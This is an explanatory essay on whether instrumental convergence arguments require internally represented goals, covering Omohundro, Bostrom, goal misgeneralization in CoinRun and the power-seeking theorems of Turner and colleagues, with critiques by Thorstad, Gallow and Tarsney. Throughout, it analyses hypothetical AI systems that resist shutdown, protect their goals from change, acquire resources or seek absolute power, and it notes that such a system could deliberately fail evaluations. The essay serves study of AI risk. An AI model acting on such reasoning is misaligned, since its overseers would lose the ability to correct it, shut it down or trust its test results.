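# Do instrumental convergence arguments require internally represented goals?

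## What is instrumental convergence, and what is an internally represented goal?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals make the same intermediate steps useful. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and takes intermediate, or instrumental, steps only because they help it reach that goal. A machine that plays chess and one that designs medicines have little in common, but each will get more done if it stays switched on and has plenty of computing power. The claim is important in AI safety because it lets people predict that systems whose final goals nobody knows would tend to avoid shutdown, gather resources and keep their options open, even if those goals sound harmless.

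The computer scientist Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show a handful of such tendencies. He called them drives because they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His example in the transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play once it is switched off, so actions that lead to a switch-off score very badly by its own measure, and it will choose others. It would play better chess with more machines to run on, so it has reason to acquire them. It also has reason to protect its goal, because its future self would stop working for chess if someone rewrote that goal.

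Omohundro's argument assumes that the robot takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether engineers build it from neural networks or theorem provers. The goal doesn't have to be explicit at the start. Omohundro thought that the robot's first designers might leave it implicit in an algorithm. On his account, a system with some ability to predict the effects of its actions would then make the goal explicit, so that later self-modifications kept serving it.

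The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument the form that most later writers quote. Certain instrumental values, he wrote, raise the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He discussed five:

- Self-preservation. An agent that is still around next year can still work on its goal next year.
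- Goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's final goals as they are. A future self with other goals would do little for the present ones.
- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning makes for better decisions.
- Technological perfection, or more efficient ways of turning what the agent has into what it values.
- Resource acquisition. Matter, energy and computing power serve almost any project. Even the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could lead to endless acquisition if resources cost nothing, because the agent could always count the paperclips once more.

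Bostrom attached exceptions to nearly all of these. For example, an agent with access to expert advice may have little need for its own intelligence, and he mentions that the sea squirt larva digests part of its brain after fixing itself to a rock. He also disliked the word "drive". People file their tax returns because they foresee the trouble that would follow if they didn't, not because they feel an inner urge to, and Bostrom's agents also act on foresight. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and he expects an agent to act on an instrumental reason because it recognises that reason.

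The behaviour should therefore stop wherever it no longer helps. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, illustrates this with chess programs. They usually protect their pawns, and a spectator might think they have a drive to do so, but they will sacrifice a pawn whenever that gives the best chance of checkmate.

Bostrom's sentence contains a "therefore", and the philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, pulls it apart at that point. He distinguishes two claims within it and adds a stronger one:

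Several instrumental values would, if attained, make an agent's final goal more likely to be realised, for a wide range of final goals and situations.

*Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those values.

*Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue instrumental goals to a degree that, if successful, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

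Goal Realization is hard to dispute because it only describes the world. Money would help with most projects, even if nobody pursued them. Goal Pursuit is a claim about what agents do, and Thorstad objects that it does not follow from Goal Realization. Money would serve many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit also requires agents that care so little about everything else that they would accept the ruin of humanity to gain power. Someone could reject that claim and still expect an AI system to sometimes avoid being shut down.

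The bank-robbery objection is based on agents having several goals, so it does not challenge the assumption that they have goals at all. Thorstad mentions another gap but does not pursue it. Many arguments from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit assume that artificial agents are well described as having goals and optimizing for them. This assumption is easy to make about a chess robot in a thought experiment, but it is much less obvious for a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training and not from a goal its designers wrote into it.

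### Rewards and policies

In reinforcement learning, the method used to train most of the agents in this debate, an agent acts, its situation (or state) changes, and the training program calculates a number called the reward using a rule called the reward function. A policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. The policy is now usually a neural network, which training adjusts so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

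In a simple example, a robot starts on square 2 of a corridor of five squares, numbered from the left. A small coin worth 4 lies on square 1, a large coin worth 10 lies on square 5, and the run ends when the robot reaches either. Designers usually also pick a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. Here, a reward that arrives after *k* moves is multiplied by γ^*k*. With γ = 0.9, the small coin, one move away, is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and the large coin, three moves away, is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. An optimal policy collects as much total discounted reward as possible, so in this case it goes right. With γ = 0.5, the coins are worth 2 and 1.25, so the optimal policy goes left. The optimal direction changes at a γ of about 0.63.

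So "always step right" is an optimal policy at γ = 0.9, even though the rule doesn't refer to coins. It would also be optimal if the designers had given the reward of 10 for touching the right-hand wall instead. Optimality is a relation between behaviour and a reward function, so we can't infer from it what goes on inside the robot.

Textbook language tends to hide the difference between the objective used to train an agent and what training produces. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an online introduction to reinforcement learning, describes the agent's goal as maximizing its cumulative reward. That is a reasonable way to set a problem, but it can be badly wrong as a description of the trained agent. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that once training is over, the network's actions depend on what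 the network has become and no longer on the objective that the designers used to train it.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration is an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). It used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles competently and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

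Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The reward function was correct, since it rewarded collecting coins, as the designers wanted. In the new levels, the agent kept its skills but applied them to something else. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents could find a coin anywhere in the level after training in which its position varied only within the rightmost fifth.

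Raw success rates are a misleading measure of how thoroughly the original kind of agent ignored the coin, because an agent running to the right will often bump into it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, reports that a standard trained agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The 3.63-point gap could simply be due to the trained agent avoiding monsters and lava better.

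The paper defines goal misgeneralization by an agent's behaviour. The definition compares two explanations of the path an agent takes: that it is pursuing some reward function, or that it is an arbitrary, unoptimized policy (a "device"). Goal misgeneralization occurs when test reward is low and the pursuit explanation gives the observed paths the higher probability. A network that represents the right-hand end of the level and steers towards it can meet that condition, but perhaps so can one with a strong habit of pressing "right" and jumping over things. Meeting the condition may therefore not show that this agent had the end of the level as a goal. Two parts of the agent had also learned different stand-ins for the coin. The part that chooses actions had learned a direction, while the critic, which estimates future reward, had also learned a location.

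### Three meanings of "the agent has a goal"

Suppose three robots in the five-square corridor all go right and collect the large coin. The first has only the rule "if the next square to the right is free, step there". The second has a memory slot that holds the large coin's position, as reported by its camera, and a rule to step towards whatever position is in the slot. The third has a model of the corridor. It simulates walking each way, adds up the discounted reward it predicts, and takes the better route.

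Telling them apart requires changing the corridor. The first change below swaps the two coins. The second returns the coins to their original places and adds a plate on square 3 that switches off any robot that steps on it.

| Inside the robot | Coins trade places | Switch-off plate on square 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A rule for stepping right | goes right, gets the small coin | steps on the plate |
| A stored target and a rule for approaching it | goes left, gets the large coin | steps on the plate |
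| Simulation and comparison of routes | goes left, gets the large coin | goes left, gets the small coin |

In the weakest sense, a system has a goal if its behaviour fits that goal. All three robots in the original corridor have the goal of getting the large coin in this sense. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examine a measure of this kind, on which a mouse in a maze has the goal of getting cheese to the extent that assuming this goal predicts its movements well. They object that the same movements may fit several goals, such as eating this cheese, eating any cheese or staving off hunger. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle. One can always describe it as perfectly achieving the goal of behaving like a bottle cap, but this description is uninformative even though it is true.

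The robot with the memory slot has a goal in a stronger sense, called a represented goal. Something inside it stands for an outcome and steers its choices, so changing the slot's contents redirects the robot. According to Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, goals characteristically combine with new knowledge to guide behaviour. Psychologists test for this in animals by teaching a rat where the water is in a maze, then moving the water. If the rat stops going to the old place after minimal training, they count this as evidence of a goal; if it carries on, they call the behaviour a habit. Bostrom mentions a similar condition in passing, that for an agent to "have" motivations, they may need to be functionally integrated with its decision-making, which would rule out a slot that nothing reads.

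The simulating robot also searches, predicting the outcomes of several candidate plans and comparing them. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimizer" for systems that search through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) use PlaNet, a real system, to explain what they mean by internally represented goals. At every step, PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead with one learned model, estimates the reward with another, and refines its plan accordingly. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's definition of planning towards such goals combines representation and search, as does much of the safety literature. The robot with the slot shows that a system can have one without the other. Hubinger and colleagues assume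 that search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient.

The robot with the stepping rule illustrates the rival view that a trained network is a bundle of heuristics. A heuristic is a learned link from features of a situation to an action, which the network follows without comparing outcomes. Hubinger and colleagues similarly say that evolution selected what plants do and that plants are not trying to achieve anything.

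Only the simulating robot avoids the plate, and it does so for the reason Omohundro gave for his chess robot. This doesn't settle the question, because whoever invents a toy robot decides what it contains. If the stepping robot had trained in corridors full of plates, it might well have also learned the rule "keep off plates", and it would then avoid being switched off without foreseeing anything. Shard theory, on which training builds up many context-triggered influences on behaviour, allows for such rules. There are also theorems about which actions optimal policies take that do not refer to the agent's internals.

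Real networks do not fit neatly into the three types either. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate small text mazes to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key, though some would have been by chance. The model's internal activity also encoded a rough map of the maze, including the location of the goal square. The same network therefore shows signs of both a represented goal and a tendency to seek a tool it no longer needs.

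Instrumental convergence arguments may apply to any agent whose behaviour fits some goal, only to agents that internally represent a goal, or only to agents that also search over plans. Ngo and colleagues considered it an open question to what extent networks without a built-in planner still plan towards goals.

The answer affects where to expect trouble. A system that searches could resist shutdown in a situation unlike anything in its training, because resisting works there. A system with learned heuristics for staying in operation would apply them in situations that resemble its training, even when they don't help, as with the useless key. The remedies also differ. More varied training is the obvious remedy for a bad habit, and scattering a few coins during training largely corrected the CoinRun agent. But Ngo and colleagues point out that if an agent plans with a biased idea of what is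 rewarding, a better model of the world can make matters worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong thing.

Whether a system has internal goals also affects how we should interpret its safety tests. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with misaligned internal goals could behave well, or deliberately fail an evaluation, when that is useful to it. A bundle of heuristics can also pass every test and go wrong later, but it would do so as the CoinRun agent did, by encountering a situation that its habits don't suit.

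## What do the theorems about optimal policies prove?

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally, using examples such as a chess-playing robot and an AI that makes paperclips. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a version of the argument mathematically, and most later theorems build on theirs. They showed that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. The proofs are about optimal policies and make no assumptions about an agent's internal structure.

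A small example illustrates the argument. A robot stands in a lobby. It can press a switch that turns it off for good, or it can go into a hall with three doors, which lead to a kitchen, a workshop and a library. It can't wait in the lobby or the hall, and it can't leave any of the three rooms once it has gone in. There are six states, four of which are permanent: off, kitchen, workshop and library.

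### Counting what an agent can still do

Turner and colleagues start without any rewards. They describe each policy by its visit distribution, which lists how often the robot will be in each state, with later visits discounted by γ. If γ is 0.9, a state that the robot enters on its first move and never leaves counts for 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 9. The robot in the lobby has four visit distributions to choose from:

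| Plan | Lobby | Hall | Off | Kitchen | Workshop | Library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the switch | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the kitchen | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the workshop | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Go to the library | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |

We calculate a plan's value under a reward function by multiplying each entry by the reward for that state and adding up the results. Suppose the rewards are 0 for the lobby, 0.3 for the hall, 0.5 for off, 0.2 for the kitchen, 0.8 for the workshop and 0.4 for the library. Pressing the switch then has a value of 9 × 0.5 = 4.5, and going to the workshop has a value of 0.9 × 0.3 + 8.1 × 0.8 = 6.75, the highest the robot can achieve.

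The visit distributions available from a state therefore describe everything the agent can still do from there. A robot in the hall has three available distributions, and a robot that is off has one.

Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by asking how well an agent in a given state would do, on average over many reward functions, if it acted optimally for each of them. Their formula for the POWER of a state *s* (they write it in capitals) is:

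POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here V is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from *s* onwards, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that. The factor in front converts a total, which would grow without limit as γ approaches 1, into something like a reward per step.

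The reward for each state is now drawn independently and uniformly from the numbers between 0 and 1. If the robot is off and that state's reward is *r*, then V is 10*r* at γ = 0.9. Subtracting the present reward leaves 9*r*, and multiplying by the factor in front, 1/9, gives *r*, which is 1/2 on average. From the hall, the same steps give the highest of the three rooms' rewards, which is 3/4 on average, so the hall has a POWER of 3/4. If someone locks the library, the robot has two rooms to choose from, and the hall's POWER drops to 2/3. These values don't depend on γ. In general, *n* lasting outcomes one step away give a POWER of *n*/(*n* + 1), so each further outcome adds less than the one before.

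For a very patient robot, with γ close to 1, only where it ends up matters. Each of its four lasting outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them lie beyond the hall, so entering the hall is optimal for three quarters of reward functions. For an impatient robot, the reward in the hall itself also matters. The probability that entering the hall is optimal is 1/2 + γ/4, which is 72.5% at γ = 0.9 and close to 50% when γ is close to 0.

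The POWER of the hall and the probability of choosing it are both 3/4 in this example, but that is a coincidence. POWER is an average of how well things could go, while the probability is how often an action is best. Turner and colleagues give a case where the action that leads to more POWER is less likely to be optimal. One action leads to a state from which three lasting outcomes can be reached, and another leads more directly to two of the same three. The first state has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3, but going there is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because the other action is more direct unless the extra outcome is the best one. So it isn't true by definition that optimal policies seek POWER.

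### What "most reward functions" means

Rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 are convenient, but nobody trains an agent on them. The theorems therefore start with any reward function and reassign its values among the states. Turner and colleagues call the set of all the resulting functions its orbit.

A reward function designed to make the robot switch itself off might give 0.9 for off, 0.4 for the kitchen, 0.2 for the workshop and 0.1 for the library. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four lasting outcomes. Off gets the 0.9 in six of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18, so the hall is best for a patient robot in those 18. Any four distinct numbers would give the same split, and shuffling the rewards of the lobby and the hall as well wouldn't change the proportion.

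The general proof uses swaps. Whenever a version of the reward function makes off the best outcome, exchanging the rewards of off and the kitchen gives a version in which the kitchen is best. Different versions stay different after the exchange, so at least as many versions favour the hall as favour the switch. In fact more favour the hall, because the workshop or the library is best in some versions, and this swap doesn't produce those.

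"Most" has a rather weak meaning here. An inequality holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many versions satisfy it strictly as satisfy the reverse. This allows a tie, although Turner and colleagues also give conditions that rule out a tie in every orbit. Each version counts equally, though they acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some versions than others.

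The result about shutdown follows from a more general one about patient agents, which maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. Such agents tend not to stay in any one state forever if they could end up in others instead. This applies as much to a robot standing in the exact centre of a room as to one that is off. But a robot can pass through the centre without staying there, whereas it can never leave the off state, so it has to avoid that state altogether. In Pac-Man, if a ghost is waiting on the left, going left leads to a single "game over" state, while going elsewhere keeps thousands of lasting outcomes in reach. Most possible reward functions for the game, including ones nothing like its usual score, therefore make it optimal for a patient player not to go left.

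Turner and colleagues also prove results that hold for every γ, but these require a stricter symmetry. Everything that can follow one action must have a step-for-step counterpart among the things that can follow the other. The robot in the lobby doesn't meet this condition because turning off takes one step and reaching a room takes two.

### Optimality without a goal inside

Suppose we give the robot a card with two instructions, "in the lobby, go to the hall" and "in the hall, go to the workshop". If the workshop has the highest reward, a patient robot that follows this card has an optimal policy, just as the robot with the stepping rule did in the corridor. The theorems cover such robots too. In the theorems, a policy is a table from states to actions, and whether it is optimal depends only on whether any other table would collect more reward.

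This version of instrumental convergence therefore doesn't require a represented goal, but it still depends on a comparison of the rooms. Omohundro's chess robot makes its comparison internally, while here the comparison is part of the definition of "optimal". Anyone who wants to apply the theorem to a real system therefore has to explain why that system's behaviour should be optimal. A search carried out by the agent would explain it, and a thorough training process might too.

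The theorems also require a finite number of states, an agent that can always tell which state it is in, and rewards that depend only on the state. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks are often only partly observable, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They still expected the main conclusions to generalize, because researchers keep bringing learned policies closer to optimality.

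The conclusion can reverse for an agent that falls short of the optimum. An optimal policy for buying lottery tickets picks the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that a person buying a ticket has the power to win. Turner and colleagues make the same point with an agent choosing between two states. The left state leads to two final outcomes that are easy to reach. The right state leads to three, but two of them each require one exact action out of an astronomically large number. If each outcome's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the right state has the higher POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. But an agent that hasn't found the two rare actions can count on only one outcome there, which is worth 1/2 on average, so it would do better on the left.

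The larger difficulty is that the theorems assume an agent's behaviour is optimal for its reward function in every state, including states next to an off switch. A network whose training never included an off switch could have collected the maximum possible reward and still do anything when it first encounters one, because no reward shaped its behaviour there. The CoinRun agent shows how far behaviour in new situations can differ from what the training reward favours, even when that reward was correct. So a theorem that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown doesn't imply that most networks trained on those reward functions will avoid it.

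Turner came to regard this as a serious mistake. In May 2023 he added a note to his earlier blog post on the theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that the post gave a "cripplingly unrealistic" picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, and that he expected it to harm readers' intuitions unless they had already absorbed his argument that reward is not what a trained agent optimizes for. The theorems remain valid. His follow-up work on them does not require optimality and relies instead on retargetability, which means that changing a parameter such as the reward function changes the outcome of a decision or training process.

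### Does the number of outcomes matter to an agent with goals?

Even if we set aside the doubts about trained networks and consider an agent that has goals and pursues them well, it is not obvious how much we can infer from the counting about what the agent will do.

Thorstad tests this by changing the environment. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and can move freely but never leave. If Dreamland has twelve states and the hall still has three rooms, a patient robot whose rewards are drawn independently from a uniform distribution will find its best outcome in Dreamland 12 times out of 15. By the same reasoning used to show that most agents avoid shutdown, most should now enter Dreamland.

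Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorems can respond in two ways, each of which has a drawback. They could accept the conclusion, but then the danger would be easy to remedy, because engineers could build a Dreamland and tell their agents about it. Or they could object that a sophisticated agent would notice that the sheep-counting states are much alike and would value them all about the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with this objection, but he points out that it gives up the way of counting states that the shutdown argument relied on. If replacing one state with twelve makes no difference to the agent, then the fact that shutdown was only one state can't have mattered much either.

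The second response can still work if it specifies more about what agents want. An agent that cares only about how many patients recover in the outside world would give all twelve Dreamland states the same reward, because the same number recover in each. The twelve states then count as one outcome, and the hall is again best for three quarters of reward functions. However, the result now depends on an assumption about which differences between states are likely to matter to an agent. That assumption is plausible for many of the jobs people want AI systems to do, but it isn't part of the theorem.

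Thorstad also objects that the theorem counts other ways an agent's values could have been arranged. These alternatives don't affect what the agent does, because it acts on the values it has. He therefore takes the argument to be about luck. On this reading, an agent that is willing to shut down could easily have had different values, so if we train many such agents, we should expect many to resist.

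Thorstad answers with an example about himself. He could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these acts at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these numbers to the four acts, 18 would have him value one of the crimes most. This is the same split as for the robot and the hall, but nobody would conclude that he had a three in four chance of becoming a criminal. His upbringing and his capacity to learn made some assignments far more likely than others. Thorstad expects the same of a superintelligent agent whose training was reasonably good, even if far from perfect.

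Turner and colleagues concede part of this. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and add only that it may be hard to find versions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The count can then serve as a starting point for someone who knows nothing about an agent's values, and the question becomes how much training changes the odds. Thorstad's analogy assumes that moral learning works about as well in machines as it did for him, which is an empirical question. The CoinRun agent behaved as if someone had moved the reward from the coin to the wall, so training can produce a rearrangement of the intended values. But it produced that particular rearrangement because the coin was always at the wall during training. Counting the possible arrangements, however many there were, wouldn't have helped anyone predict it.

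Even agents that seek POWER are not necessarily dangerous. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad replies that an agent with a lot of POWER is in a good position to get what it values, which might be saving the whales.

### Survival, later choices and absolute power

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow sets aside doubts about whether an intelligent machine must have desires. He assumes that his imaginary superintelligence, Sia, has them and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility in any decision she faces. This is a stronger requirement than the one on the robot, whose card only had to be optimal in one building. He then supposes that Sia's desires are random. Each complete way the world could go gets a number for how much she wants it, and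 these numbers are independent, with the same average and a symmetric spread around it.

With desires like these, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse in any one-off decision. So if one act keeps her running and another shuts her down, she is just as likely to prefer shutdown.

That doesn't contradict the three quarters for the hall, because the hall gave the robot a further choice. If a guard in the hall instead pushed the robot through a door at random, a patient robot would have to compare being off with a gamble on three rooms, and it would prefer the gamble for exactly half of reward functions.

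Gallow finds the same effect of later choices in his own model. Every day, Sia can take the prize on offer or wait for the next one, and the game ends when she takes a prize. If there are four prizes and the strength of her desire for each is drawn independently from the same distribution, the first will be her favourite only a quarter of the time, so she has a 75% chance of waiting on day one. She is likely to protect her desires for a similar reason. If she keeps them, she will be able to choose between two outcomes later according to what she wants now. If she lets someone change them, her future self will pick one particular outcome whatever she wants now. In the simplest version, she prefers to keep them about two times in three. Gallow also finds that when Sia has three or more acts to choose from, she has a mild preference for those that leave less to chance.

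So he agrees with Turner and colleagues that random goals favour keeping choices open, but he denies that this amounts to a preference for staying alive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she plays and survives, she faces the same choice again. Roulette leads to more choices, so random desires make her more likely to play. He also doubts that a preference for later choices would turn Sia against humanity, because other thinking agents tend to force more decisions on her, and a world without people might offer fewer. Finally, he warns against reading "more likely than the alternatives" as "likely". Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500 million than 456,034, but still isn't likely to say 500 million.

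*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) gives the best reply to the claim that survival is an even bet. Gallow's Sia can have a separate desire about every detail of the future, including whether she is on or off and how she got there, but Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes. By doing nothing, an agent that survives can usually produce the same odds of those outcomes as if it had been destroyed, and it normally has other options too. Tarsney proves that, under these conditions, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose survival.

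The result can be much stronger than "more likely than not". Suppose there are three possible outcomes, each with a probability of one third if the agent is destroyed. If the agent survives, it can move ten percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other, so it can make its favourite outcome more likely and its least favourite less likely. Every agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes therefore prefers to survive, and would accept at least a small risk or loss to do so. Tarsney makes a similar case for information, which an agent can always ignore, and a more tentative one for money, energy and computing power.

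Whether Gallow's model or Tarsney's suits a given machine depends on whether the machine has an intrinsic preference about being on or off. Gallow argues that agents can have such preferences in real decisions. For example, a machine that values calculating the digits of π might not want to stop calculating to seize resources. Tarsney allows that an agent could be averse to seeking power as such, but suggests that if we know nothing about its preferences, we have no reason to think an aversion more likely than an attraction.

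Tarsney is less optimistic about using power in general to predict choices, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two abilities. A veto lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one disaster is certain to succeed with the veto, but succeeds five times in six with the boost. An agent that wants only one outcome succeeds one time in three with the veto and half the time with the boost. Which ability is more powerful therefore depends on the agent's goals. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose.

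Someone must supply a distribution of rewards before the POWER formula can produce a number, so the formula only appears to avoid this problem. With independent uniform rewards, the veto and the boost have equal POWER, at 0.6, but other distributions would favour one or the other. Turner and colleagues note that if the only reward is for being off, being off has the greatest POWER.

A defender of instrumental convergence can reply that people know something about the goals of an agent they have trained. Even a rough idea of whether the agent is easy or hard to satisfy would settle the choice between the veto and the boost. This is a good reply, but it relies on knowing how particular agents come to have their goals, and the argument was originally appealing because it didn't require that knowledge.

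Tarsney makes an exception for agents that could gain absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No expected-utility maximizer can do better than that, whatever it wants, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. The problem of ranking therefore matters much less for an agent with a real chance of gaining such power. He thinks we would learn relatively little from instrumental convergence about AI systems in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for anything close to absolute power and trying to get it is risky.

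The best reply to the exception is that it considers what an agent would gain from absolute power but not what it would risk by seeking it. Suppose an agent would get a utility of 1 from absolute power and 0 from a failed attempt. If it can expect 0.2 without trying, an attempt is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 20%, but if it can expect 0.95, the chance must be above 95%. Tarsney accepts that an agent wouldn't be tempted if its prospects were already good enough or if seeking power meant giving up enough. He also points out that one agent's power doesn't always reduce another's. For example, if friends ordering a pizza are all too polite to disagree, each of them has absolute power over the toppings.

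## Does the result hold for agents that are not optimal?

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the counting argument doesn't depend on optimality. It only needs retargetability, which means that changing a setting can redirect decisions from one outcome to another. Agents that maximize a utility function, agents that settle for a good enough result, and some training processes all have this property.

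### Six ways to value three endings

Their example is a version of Pac-Man with three possible endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him immediately. If he goes right, he survives and can end the game with either a cherry or an apple. A decision rule receives a utility for each ending and picks an ending. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the endings in six ways. The table shows Pac-Man's chance of surviving under each assignment for four decision rules.

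| Utility of death, cherry, apple | Maximizer | Minimizer | Boltzmann-rational | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0% | 100% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0% | 100% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 5, 10, 0 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 5, 0, 10 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 0, 10, 5 | 100% | 0% | almost 100% | 100% |
| 0, 5, 10 | 100% | 0% | almost 100% | 100% |
| Average | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

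The maximizer picks the ending with the highest utility. It dies under two assignments and survives under four, as we would expect from the theorem about optimal policies. The minimizer picks the ending with the lowest utility, and it also survives under four. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses at random but is more likely to choose better endings. Here, the probability of each ending is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its utility. The satisficer picks at random among the endings with a utility of at least 3. It is as likely to die as to survive under four assignments and certain to survive under the other two, so no assignment makes death more likely than survival.

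The averages are the same because all four rules depend only on the utilities, not on which ending has which utility. Each ending therefore gets an equal share of the choices across the six assignments, and two of the three endings require Pac-Man to survive. Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version of this for every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. Their proof also covers an agent that draws a few options at random and takes the best, and one that picks at random from the top tenth.

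This weakens the case that a paperclip-making AI would be safer if asked for at least 100 paperclips instead of as many as possible. If most outcomes with at least 100 paperclips require the AI to stay switched on, an AI that picks one of those outcomes at random will usually stay on.

The general theorem only requires a setting whose values we can shuffle, and this doesn't have to be a utility function. Suppose someone gives Pac-Man a number from 1 to 6, and he goes to the ghost if the number is 1 and survives otherwise. The number has nothing to do with what is good for Pac-Man, but he still survives for five settings out of six. A rule that ignores its setting and picks one of the three endings at random also qualifies, since it survives two times in three. Tarsney objects that the power-seeking theorems, including this one, assume an agent that maximizes a discounted sum of rewards or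 has been trained to do so. His objection accurately describes the examples from reinforcement learning, but not the general theorem.

### What retargetability means

Let A be a set of outcomes, such as death, and let B be another, such as the two fruits. The procedure has a setting θ, and f(A | θ) is the probability that it produces an outcome in A when the setting is θ. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a way of shuffling the setting, φ, that turns every setting favouring A into one favouring B:

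if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(A | φ·θ) < f(B | φ·θ)

In Pac-Man, φ could swap the utilities of death and the cherry. The same φ has to work for every θ that favours death.

The main theorem uses several shuffles at once. It requires *n* of them, and they have to meet three conditions:

- Each shuffle turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B.
- The new settings are among those under consideration.
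- Two different shuffles never produce the same setting, even if they start from different ones.

Under these conditions, at least *n* times as many settings in every orbit favour B as favour A.

To prove this, suppose that *k* settings in an orbit favour A. Applying one shuffle to all of them gives *k* settings that favour B, and these are all different because we can undo a shuffle. Applying another shuffle to the original settings gives *k* more, which can't overlap with the previous ones because of the third condition. With *n* shuffles, we get *nk* different settings that favour B.

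For the maximizing Pac-Man, *k* and *n* are both 2. The assignments that favour death are 10, 5, 0 and 10, 0, 5. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry gives 5, 10, 0 and 0, 10, 5. Swapping the utilities of death and the apple gives 0, 5, 10 and 5, 0, 10. The maximizer survives under these four swapped assignments and no others.

The earlier theorem only guaranteed that at least as many versions of a reward function favour survival as favour shutdown. This theorem gives a ratio, which is three to one for the robot in the lobby and at least 500 to one if survival leads to 500 times as many lasting outcomes as death. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that in the full game of Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal to die immediately.

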